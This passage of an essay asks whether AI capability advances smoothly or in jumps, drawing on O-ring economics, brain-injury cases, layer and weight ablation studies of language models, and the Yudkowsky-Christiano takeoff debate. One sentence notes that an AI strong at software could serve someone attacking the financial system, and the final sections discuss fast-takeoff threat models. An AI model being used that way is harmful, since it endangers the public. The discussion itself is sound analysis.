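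Kremer supports the model with broad facts, such as the tendency of rich countries to specialise in complicated products, but grants that each fact may have other causes. He also discusses exceptions, such as a cockpit with two pilots, where one serves as a backup. If each pilot performs properly 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, at least one will perform properly 99 percent of the time. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a class of "foolproof" jobs in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one.

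An economy can contain both kinds of job, and a mind can probably face both kinds of task. A single bad step ruins a proof, but a long list of mediocre suggestions may be as useful as a short list of good ones. If so, no single exponent describes a mind, because how much strengths can make up for weaknesses depends partly on the task.

### When machines take over some of the tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the product rule to AI. Imas goes through the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In the model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The firm can rent a machine that performs a task at a fixed quality, which frees the worker's time for the remaining tasks.

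With ten tasks, automating one lets the worker spend a ninth more time on each of the other nine. Their combined contribution rises by a factor of (10/9)⁹, or about 2.6, so output increases as long as the machine is at least 39 percent as good at its task as the worker was. A mediocre machine can therefore be very useful when a person does the tasks it can't. The requirement gets stricter as more tasks are automated. When only one task is left, the worker spends all their time on it, and a machine has to be ten times as good as the worker originally was for replacing the worker to raise output.

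Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt several machines at once even though the machines improve smoothly. In an example with two machines, a firm's output is worth 100, and each machine costs 45 and would multiply output by the same factor. At a factor of 1.37, one machine adds 37 and both together add 88, so the firm buys neither. At 1.38, one machine still adds less than it costs, but both together add just over 90 and cost 90, so the firm buys both. This tiny improvement in the machines raises output from 100 to 190 but hardly changes the firm's profit.

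*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by another mechanism. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that the machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

These jumps are in adoption and output, not in what the machines can do, and they are mostly theoretical so far. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* lists evidence of lumpy adoption as one of the things researchers still need to collect.

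### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic growth using a generalised mean with a negative exponent, *p*. Economists usually describe compensability by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can replace less of another, and *p* = (σ − 1)/σ. The paper sets σ at 0.3, so *p* is about −2.3, and weak components lower the result more than they would in a harmonic mean, where *p* = −1.

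With any negative exponent, the total stays finite even if performance at some tasks is infinite. In the ten-component example, a mind with nine infinitely good abilities and a tenth at 1 would have a capability of only 2.7. Jones and Tonetti make the same kind of calculation for an economy in which machines do, with infinite productivity, all the mental work that now accounts for a third of GDP. GDP rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rises by half if σ is 0.5, more than triples if σ is 0.75, and becomes infinite if σ is 1.

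Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, but if they can never do 5 percent of tasks, it eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Yet in a simulation based on the past record of American business, growth accelerates slowly and looks the same for about 75 years whether or not a small share of tasks always requires people. During that time, it would be almost impossible to tell from aggregate figures whether machines will ever do the last tasks.

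Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because breaking a chain requires damage to only one link. A system that was superhuman at software but poor at many other tasks might be of limited use to an employer and still very useful to someone attacking the financial system.

The evidence for a low σ comes from economic data. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies whose preferred estimate is 0.3. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew immensely. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. This is decent evidence about an economy, but it doesn't measure how planning and memory combine in a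 mind.

The growth forecasts are less reliable. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, their estimate for American business as a whole of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest of the economists' scenarios, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier than they assume (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

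### Thresholds with nothing missing

In a chain reaction, output can change enormously although every component was present all along. When an atom splits in a nuclear reactor, it releases particles that split *k* further atoms on average. Those split *k*² more, and so on, so one starting event leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

events, as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1 the sum has no limit.

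Thinking might work partly like this, with *k* as the number of further useful ideas that each idea leads to. Suppose an idea leads to another only if ten components all work, so that *k* is the product of their qualities. With every component at 0.99, *k* is about 0.90 and each starting idea yields about 10 ideas in total. Improving each component by less than 1 percent, to 0.999, raises the total to about 100.

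Crossing the threshold where the total becomes unlimited doesn't necessarily cause sudden growth. If *k* is 1.001, each generation of events is only 0.1% larger than the last, and the reaction takes about 700 generations to double. People who track the right quantity can also see the threshold coming. If *k* starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 a year, the total goes from 10 to 20 in five years and to 100 in nine, and it has no limit in the tenth. But 1 divided by the total falls in a straight line from 0.10 to 0 over the same period. In practice, the fuel or the supply of easy ideas would eventually run out, so the total would stay finite.

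Jones and Tonetti's model has a threshold of the same form. More output pays for more research, which leads to more automation and so to more output. If Φ is the strength of this loop and *n* is population growth, long-run economic growth is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), so the threshold is Φ = 1. At a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, but the economy takes generations to get near that rate. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, Φ is about 2. Even then, explosive growth takes about 40 years to arrive, because the tasks that still need people limit output, even as those tasks become fewer.

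### When one component can do another's work

All these models start from a fixed list of components. Kremer recognised that the list is partly a matter of choice. A waiter's work can be counted as one task done with a skill of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) each done with a skill of about 0.99. The product is the same either way, but the average depends on how the components are divided. If nine components are at 1 and one is at 0, the average is 0.9, but splitting the missing component into two lowers the average to 0.82 for the same system.

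The main objection to the models is that strong components may make up for a missing one. A person with a bad memory can keep a diary, and a person who can't do mental arithmetic can use paper. Even a poor substitute prevents the total failure that the models predict. If the tenth component is missing but the other nine can do its job with a quality of 0.3, the product is 0.3 instead of 0, and the geometric mean is 0.89.

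Firms find such workarounds too. Kremer describes how McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia and wasn't allowed to import it, so the company arranged its own production. This made the production chain longer, so more could go wrong. A mind's workaround for a missing component would probably have a drawback too, since it would take time from other work. This is the reverse of Gans and Goldfarb's focus effect.

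Jones and Tonetti build substitution into their model by separating a task from the procedure that performs it. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and with a tractor. Similarly, a mind may need something that does the job of long-term memory without needing any particular memory mechanism. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the strict rules for jobs that can be done in only one way, but it makes the missing-gear argument depend on there being such a job. Gans adds that the jobs themselves can change. After AI takes over part of a radiologist's work, a hospital may divide the rest among different people or combine it with other duties, so a study that holds the old job description fixed could miss much of the effect.

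To choose between the models, researchers would need to measure each component separately, set it to several levels and record what the whole system can do at each level. Removing a component shows whether the system needs it, but not how capability changes as the component improves. If a crude version of the component restored most of the capability, that would favour the geometric mean, while a steady rise would favour the product or the minimum. Weakening two components at once would distinguish the product from the minimum, since halving both leaves a quarter of the output under the product and half under the minimum.

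The scale for output also has to show how much more one system accomplishes than another, because the geometric mean and the product rank systems identically. Researchers would have to test the system twice, once immediately after the change and again after it has had time to find another way to do the task. A large loss that later shrinks would be evidence of substitution, while one that persists would suggest that the component does something the other components can't.

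To settle whether AI capability advances smoothly or in jumps, researchers would have to run these experiments and also track how fast each component is improving, which one is furthest behind and, if ideas lead to further ideas, how close *k* is to 1.

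## Brains and neural networks with parts missing

In the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that memory was spread widely through the brain. One reason was the work of the psychologist Karl Lashley, whose results suggested that memory loss depends more on how much of the cortex an injury destroys than on which part (*A little history goes a long way*). Such a system shows graceful degradation, meaning that its performance declines roughly in proportion to the damage. If the whole mind worked this way, it would resemble the system whose capability is the average of its components.

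Later evidence shows that the location of the missing part often matters a great deal. This evidence comes from people who have lost part of the brain to injury, illness or surgery, and from ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or disable part of an artificial neural network to see what that part contributed.

### Losing the ability to form new memories

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M., to treat severe epilepsy. Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain uses to form lasting memories of events. The seizures eased, but according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Molaison could afterwards hold new information for only about 30 seconds. He didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom.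 But he could still learn motor skills, and *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he eventually learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day.

His IQ stayed above average. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71–72. Seven other patients, all adults with hippocampal damage, had a mean IQ of 105 and no problems in any area except memory in *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*.

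If intelligence were a product of several abilities, with long-term memory as one of the factors, these scores should have collapsed. One reason they didn't is probably that IQ tests consist of short questions, which people answer within seconds or from knowledge they gained years ago, so the tests hardly use the ability these patients had lost. Work and study use it much more. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a 24-year-old PhD student whose hippocampi were both damaged by inflammation. His verbal IQ was 116, and his language and perception were normal, but his memory was so poor that he had to give up the degree.

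The separation between memory and intelligence may also look sharper than it is. Researchers who study amnesia look for patients with little else wrong, so people with wider problems are less likely to appear in the literature. Molaison himself had some difficulties with language. About half of his hippocampus also remained, although nobody established whether that half worked.

### Children who grew up with a damaged hippocampus

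Molaison was about 27 when he had his operation, and he kept the language and most of the knowledge he had learned before it. A child with similar damage has to learn these things with an impaired memory. In 1997 Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged in childhood. All three had great difficulty remembering events, but their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge were normal when the researchers tested them as adolescents or young adults.

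Researchers have since followed Jon, who has the same condition, developmental amnesia. He was born at 26 weeks and weighed less than a kilogram. People had noticed his memory problems by the time he was five. At 28, according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, he forgot television programmes he had just seen and often couldn't say what he had done earlier in the day. Yet he had gone through a normal school and had an IQ of 114. Another man, KA, whose brain had lacked oxygen around birth, scored 97 for intelligence and 53 for memory in *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding*.

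Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call this pattern a conundrum because these patients learn general facts from events they can't remember. If people normally learned facts by first storing memories of the events where they encountered them, Jon should know very little. Either the brain has a second way to learn facts, or other regions can take over the work of the hippocampus well enough for a person to learn in school.

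It's also possible that the damaged hippocampus was still partly working. In the three original cases, it had between 43 and 61 percent of its normal volume. However, *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* cites a suggestion that a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40 percent has probably lost nearly all its neurons. If that's right, the damage was much worse than the scans suggest, but the volumes alone can't settle the question.

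Sources also disagree about when the injuries happened. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* places one at birth and the others at ages four and nine, while *Slowly learned but not forgotten* places two at birth. The timing matters because a newborn's brain can presumably reorganise itself more than a nine-year-old's. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* adds that damage in middle childhood, or even early adolescence, can lead to the same pattern, so the preserved learning doesn't seem to require an injury in infancy.

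### Language, reasoning and the size of an injury

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports on two people with global aphasia, its most severe form, whose strokes had destroyed most of the brain's language regions. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, one named 24 of 60 and the other named two. Both could still understand events shown to them without words, although these regions are active in healthy people doing the same task.

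Some other patients with severe aphasia reason badly. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that the studies disagree because they tested people with different language impairments. Patients who have mainly lost grammar often still know what words mean and may still be able to talk to themselves silently. The two people in the picture study, for example, did well at matching words to pictures. Patients who fail that test and can't produce meaningful speech tend to do poorly on reasoning problems too.

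Poor reasoning in people with severe aphasia doesn't prove that reasoning needs language, because a large stroke may have damaged separate regions for each. A patient who has lost one ability but kept the other is better evidence, because this shows that the second can work without the first. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reports that among 17 people with global aphasia, one group had almost normal abilities apart from language and another was severely impaired in everything. How well the patients understood speech didn't predict which group they were in. This suggests that adults can reason without most of their language, though it's unclear whether they still can after also losing the meanings of words.

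Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is harder to separate from the rest of the mind. Woolgar and colleagues reported in 2010 that it fell as the volume of damage to certain frontal and parietal regions rose. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes the link as selective to those regions, which are also active when healthy people do many kinds of demanding task. Lashley's rule may therefore hold within this network of regions even though it fails for the brain as a whole.

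The evidence for this is mixed. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* criticises many earlier studies for using tests that don't really measure fluid intelligence and for describing the injuries crudely. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a standard reasoning test with visual patterns. Even if Woolgar and colleagues are right, their patients had lost only part of the network, so the results show what happens when a general ability gets weaker. A mind with none of that ability could be much worse off than the trend suggests.

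### Small injuries with very large effects

A small injury to the brainstem can put a person into a coma. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* reports that brainstem injuries that caused a coma were much more likely than those that didn't to include damage to one small area of the upper brainstem, the pontine tegmentum. The cortex is far larger but has no equivalent spot. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 171 people with cortical injuries, 107 of whom had lost consciousness at least briefly, and found no single location that explained why some lost consciousness and others didn't.

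The brainstem is a very clear example of a small part that a whole mind depends on. It keeps the cortex awake, and without its input the cortex falls into slow rhythms like those of sleep. But it doesn't do the mind's reasoning or store its knowledge, so a comatose person may have nearly all the machinery of intelligence intact but unable to run.

The missing-gear argument requires a part that developers could overlook while finishing everything else. A part like the brainstem is a poor candidate, because a system without it does nothing. Developers would notice at once, and without any behaviour to observe, they couldn't tell whether the other components worked.

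The patient EVR is a better example of a gap that people could overlook. He was a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. He then lost tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a large tumour. Eslinger and Damasio described the results in 1985. As *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* summarises them, his IQ was still above 130, and he did well on tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. Yet he couldn't do his job properly, and simple tasks took him hours. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt after a risky business venture and divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours.

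One explanation is that the examiner in a test supplies what EVR lacked, by setting the goal, stating the rules, saying when to start and moving on to the next question. At home or at work, people have to do these things for themselves. Research on other patients fits this explanation. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on several classic executive tests only to the extent that they have lost fluid intelligence. But on multitasking tests, where they have to manage several goals without prompting, they do worse than their fluid intelligence predicts.

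EVR is therefore the closest human counterpart to Christiano's imagined AI that has most abilities but manages its own thinking badly. He lost most of his value as an employee, even though he seemed to have lost almost nothing on tests. He could still describe sensible plans, so he might have done useful work if someone had told him what to do next and when to stop. The comparison isn't exact, because the surgery also changed his personality. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* cites him as a case of reduced concern for other people, which may explain some of the trouble in his marriages and his business.

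A young brain doesn't always make up for such an injury. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a boy who was an excellent student until he was nine, when an iron bar fractured his skull. He became distractible and quarrelsome, and his behaviour got worse as he grew up. By 40 he had a job as a civil servant but was still attacking people for trivial reasons. The children with hippocampal damage did fairly well at school, so whether a growing brain can work around a missing part seems to depend on which part is missing. However, the boy is a single case, and much of the account rests on what he and his mother remembered.

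### Deleting layers from a language model

A large language model is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer calculates a correction and adds it to the numbers it received, so the final result is the starting numbers plus all the corrections. The corrections aren't independent, because each layer works on what the earlier ones produced. Deleting a few layers could therefore matter even if each correction is small, and the only way to find out how much is to try it.

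Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted runs of neighbouring layers that changed their input least, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. They could remove 40 percent or more of the layers in Meta's Llama-2-70B with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Somewhere between 40 and 50 percent, the score dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came earlier in other models, at about 35 percent for Mistral-7B and 20 percent for the Qwen family.

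After the brief retraining, the model's error in predicting the next word rose slowly and steadily, even as its test score collapsed. The same damage can therefore look gradual or sudden, depending on the measure.

Mathematical ability was much more fragile than knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-2-70B began to do worse as soon as the researchers deleted anything. Later studies found the same weakness in newer models. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the intact models wrote. A version of Llama kept nearly 90 percent of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on tasks where it had to write the answer.

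Shrestha and colleagues also retrained some of the cut-down models on GSM8K problems. The deletion had cut Llama's score from 79.3 to 0.9 percent, and retraining brought it back to 51.5 percent. Qwen fell from 89.4 to 2.1 percent and recovered to 65.2. Mistral, which originally scored 46.1 percent, recovered to only 11.3. The remaining layers took over some of the lost work but not all of it, though Shrestha and colleagues had only modest computing power for the retraining and don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

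Removing layers lowered scores most on problems that needed long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics competition, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The intact model did better when it could reason for longer, but with two or three layers missing it gained little from the extra time. Another model, missing just one layer, fell into loops, repeating the same statement or repeatedly questioning a correct answer. Retraining Qwen3-8B on 10,000 worked examples after removing two or three layers helped, but its performance stayed well below the original.

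*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that a reasoning model lost only 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K after pruning (the removal of less important parts of a network), but lost 14 on the harder AIME problems. Its GSM8K answers also roughly doubled in length, from 386 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem to 799. The model may have been making up for weaker steps by taking more of them. But its answers may simply have become wordier, since it added the most text on the easiest problems.

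Long problems suffer partly because small errors add up over many steps, as they do in a mind that manages its own thinking badly. But deleting layers can also do damage when there are no such steps. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer, so errors couldn't build up. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama still made it much worse at these sums. Deleting certain other layers made models lose track of brackets in computer code, and deleting some layers had almost no effect. So at least some layers do particular jobs that others can't immediately take over, and an average over many deletions hides this.

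### One weight among billions

A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that changing a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, says that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than that one, did only slight harm.

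The super weight sits in an early layer and produces one enormous value, which later layers pass along almost unchanged. This value makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, the model produces far too many of them and few words with any content.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. They removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In one, OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from under 10 to about 42,000, although accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73 to 60.5 percent. For five other models they had no list, so they removed the largest weights instead, and this had no effect. They conclude that not every language model has this weakness, which may be right. But the original research had shown that a weight's size is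 a poor guide to whether it is critical, so the method may have missed super weights in these models.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models and found similar weak points in larger units. They ruined one model with 72 billion weights by switching off three of its 1.1 billion neurons. When they asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent with one critical neuron off, 46 percent with two off and 0.0005 percent with three off. These neurons may back one another up, like Kremer's two pilots, so that the model fails only when all of them are off. If so, experiments that remove one part at a time will underestimate how much a system depends on a group of parts.

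Some models divide their layers into many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed ten of the 15,677 experts in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on five hard tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.6 to 1.8 percent. Removing randomly chosen experts left the average at 75.5. The model could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 3.3 to 5.2 and was a misleading guide to how much problem-solving ability it had lost.

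A super weight is like a missing gear in that restoring one number turns a useless system into a capable one. But developers would never encounter this situation when building a model normally, because training adjusts all the weights together. There is no stage at which billions of weights are finished and the crucial one is still missing. The discovery shows that capability can depend on a tiny component, which is relevant to whether a mind with most of its parts would be partly intelligent, but it provides very little evidence about how capability grows.

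The most critical part of a network is not necessarily the best one to improve. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and left everything else fixed. Accuracy on the science questions dropped from 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same parts of the network instead raised accuracy to 64 percent. Most of the large weights were probably not true super weights, but the result still suggests that a network can depend heavily on a part without gaining anything from adjusting that part alone.

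### Losing a part and never having had it

Nearly all of these patients and networks lost a part they once had, whereas an AI system that lacks a component has usually never had it. This biases the comparison in two opposite directions. Losing a part may do more harm than never having had it, because the rest of the system developed to rely on it. But it may also do less harm, because the system keeps what the part helped it learn. Molaison still had the knowledge he had gained before his operation, adults with aphasia may have learned many of their concepts through language, and a pruned network keeps whatever the deleted layers helped the others learn.

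Children with developmental amnesia had much less time to benefit from a healthy hippocampus, which reduces the second bias. But their brains had years to develop other ways to learn. The rest of the brain also evolved in animals that had a hippocampus, and it came with abilities that an engineered system might not have.

Researchers can train a neural network in a way that discourages a chosen part from forming, which they can't do with a child's brain. The best-studied example is the induction head, a small mechanism that copies from earlier text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a passage, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. Induction heads form suddenly during training, at about the same time that models get better at in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Some researchers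 therefore suspected that in-context learning in general depends on induction heads.

The effect of deleting induction heads from a trained model seems to support this. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models had learned to predict artificial sequences from examples in their input. Without their induction heads, they did no better than chance, and a larger model without its induction heads did much worse than before. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect.

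Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead trained a model from the beginning in a way that discouraged induction heads. Wherever copying would have given the right next word, they ignored the model's prediction, so training didn't reward copying. The model formed fewer and weaker induction heads and became much worse at repeating random sequences. They then tested it on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for a normally trained model. When the answer never appeared among the examples, it did better than the normal model, with 22.1 percent against 15.1.

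The part that seemed essential when researchers removed it was thus largely unnecessary for a model trained with less of it. However, the two experiments used different tasks. Predicting repetitive artificial sequences depends heavily on copying, which Şahin and colleagues' model was also bad at. Their main results also come from a single training run of each model, and all the scores were low. The safest reading is that induction heads are necessary for copying and that many other kinds of in-context learning can develop without the usual sudden increase in induction heads.

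A network may also already contain a substitute for a missing part. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled the heads that copy text token by token. The models began to paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly, using a second set of heads that carries over the meaning of whole words. Networks also develop less of a part during training if designers build it in. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which have a built-in copying module, developed four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. A capable network therefore does not necessarily need every part found in another successful network.

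The same may be true of the enormous values that super weights produce. Su and colleagues found that the critical experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B generate similar values, and that deleting three experts eliminates these values and cuts the model's GSM8K score from 90 to 42 percent. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with a different internal design that suppressed the enormous values, and these models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. The values seem to result from one common design, and the rest of the network then learns to rely on them. Good text prediction doesn't show that the redesigned models also reason as well as ordinary ones, because DeepSeek-R1 could still predict text fairly well after it had lost nearly all its ability to solve problems.

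Even these experiments don't quite produce a mind built without a part. Şahin and colleagues took away the reward for copying, but their network had an ordinary architecture and could still form some induction heads. An AI whose architecture lacks the parts for some ability might find another way to do the same job during training, as Jon's brain may have done with facts, or it might have nothing to build a substitute from.

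## Humans and chimpanzees

A chimpanzee remembers where food is, uses simple tools and keeps track of its allies and rivals. It has never had whatever lets people do algebra, so it is a better example of a mind built without a part than a person who has lost that part would be. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six million years ago, and the two brains look much alike, but only humans have travelled to the moon. Some AI theorists conclude that a few changes can add general ability to a mind all at once, and that this could happen in AI too.

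### From a last gear to a threshold

Yudkowsky offered this comparison only as a light suggestion in 2008 and took it further in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in intelligence almost certainly comes from how the brain processes information rather than its size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, had been enough to produce a person, evolution would probably have produced people much sooner.

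Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that evolution didn't meet sharply diminishing returns on the way to humans, and that the improvement didn't take a hundredfold increase in hardware. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If more thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better processing must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Both inferences seem right, but they describe a long series of changes, each useful enough to justify the energy it used, which is also what one would expect if individual ability rose smoothly.

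*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a newer version of the argument in which the climb was smooth. People have no special brain module for engineering. Humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and the main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Brains in the human lineage got slightly bigger and slightly better, one step at a time, and a huge gap still opened between the two species. It compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which a little more uranium can push past its threshold.

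This version doesn't need a last gear, so it avoids the objection that natural selection can't leave one out. However, it fits badly with the older version, which attributed almost all the difference to processing and very little to size. The newer version mentions differences in wiring but calls the human brain basically a larger, slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. If size is what matters, AI models have already grown enough that they could have crossed the threshold. According to the online material, GPT-2, an early language model, had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases. Language models improved enormously over those years, but no single fourfold increase turned the equivalent of a chimpanzee into the equivalent of a person. However, weights and brain tissue aren't really comparable, and the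 threshold could still be higher.

Fossils also suggest that brain size alone is a poor explanation for differences in intelligence. According to *Evolution of human intelligence*, Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than modern people. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the island of Flores, had a brain of about 380 cubic centimetres, which would be small even for a chimpanzee. Yet the species apparently used fire and made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about three times as large.

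Yudkowsky and Soares rightly admit in their online material that nobody knows which change took humans over the threshold, or whether AI needs a model three or four times larger or a new architecture and a decade of research to cross it. Their argument therefore can't predict when a jump will come, but it does support preparing for one early, which is what they use it for.

### What evolution was selecting for

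Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. In a passage that Ngo (2020) quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that evolution wasn't primarily selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities are largely independent of what a chimpanzee has to do to leave descendants, so it shouldn't be surprising if some simple change would greatly improve them.

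If a breeder selects dogs for their coats for a hundred generations and then switches to selecting for herding, herding ability will rise steeply. The rise is due only to the change in aims, so it doesn't show that herding depends on one last component. Christiano thinks something like this happened to human ancestors when conditions began to favour culture and technology. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so they should find the simple changes that increase it early. An AI at roughly a chimpanzee's level should therefore be a good deal more useful than a chimpanzee.

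He also gives reasons why evolution would select only weakly for culture, even though culture turned out to be valuable. Evolution doesn't select for skills based on how much they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a lot.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, after Yudkowsky had commented on it. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are useless for engineering because their intelligence isn't general, not because they weren't selected to be useful. Building the first nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors dealt with. Evolution couldn't have prepared a species for each field separately. It selected humans for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain happened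 to be general enough for these other fields too.

This is a good explanation of why humans can do so many things that evolution never selected for. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, because it assumes that the parts of generality come more or less all together. If a mind can be somewhat general, developers can select for that too. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He expected the path to look at least somewhat different when people aim at generality, and he described the AI systems of the time as broad but shallow, already covering many kinds of problem that chimpanzees can't. But he didn't think anyone could conclude from this that a slightly-less-than-human AI would come first and have a modest effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

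### Would developers find the simple changes sooner?

Ngo, another AI safety researcher, divided Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The other is that AI developers will continually select for whatever makes their systems more capable. He gave these claims very rough probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. The reply holds only if both are true, which has a 15 percent chance if they are independent. A commenter made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many layers of argument and counterargument, he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

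Chimpanzees have good memories and fairly good social skills, so Ngo asked why they have nothing like a simple language. The explanation that best fits Christiano's view is that culture would have helped them, but evolution had trouble selecting for it. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and listeners have to trust what they hear. Ngo gave this explanation a 45 percent probability, although he noted that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation that face similar obstacles. He gave 15 percent to the idea that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve without a lot of preparation.

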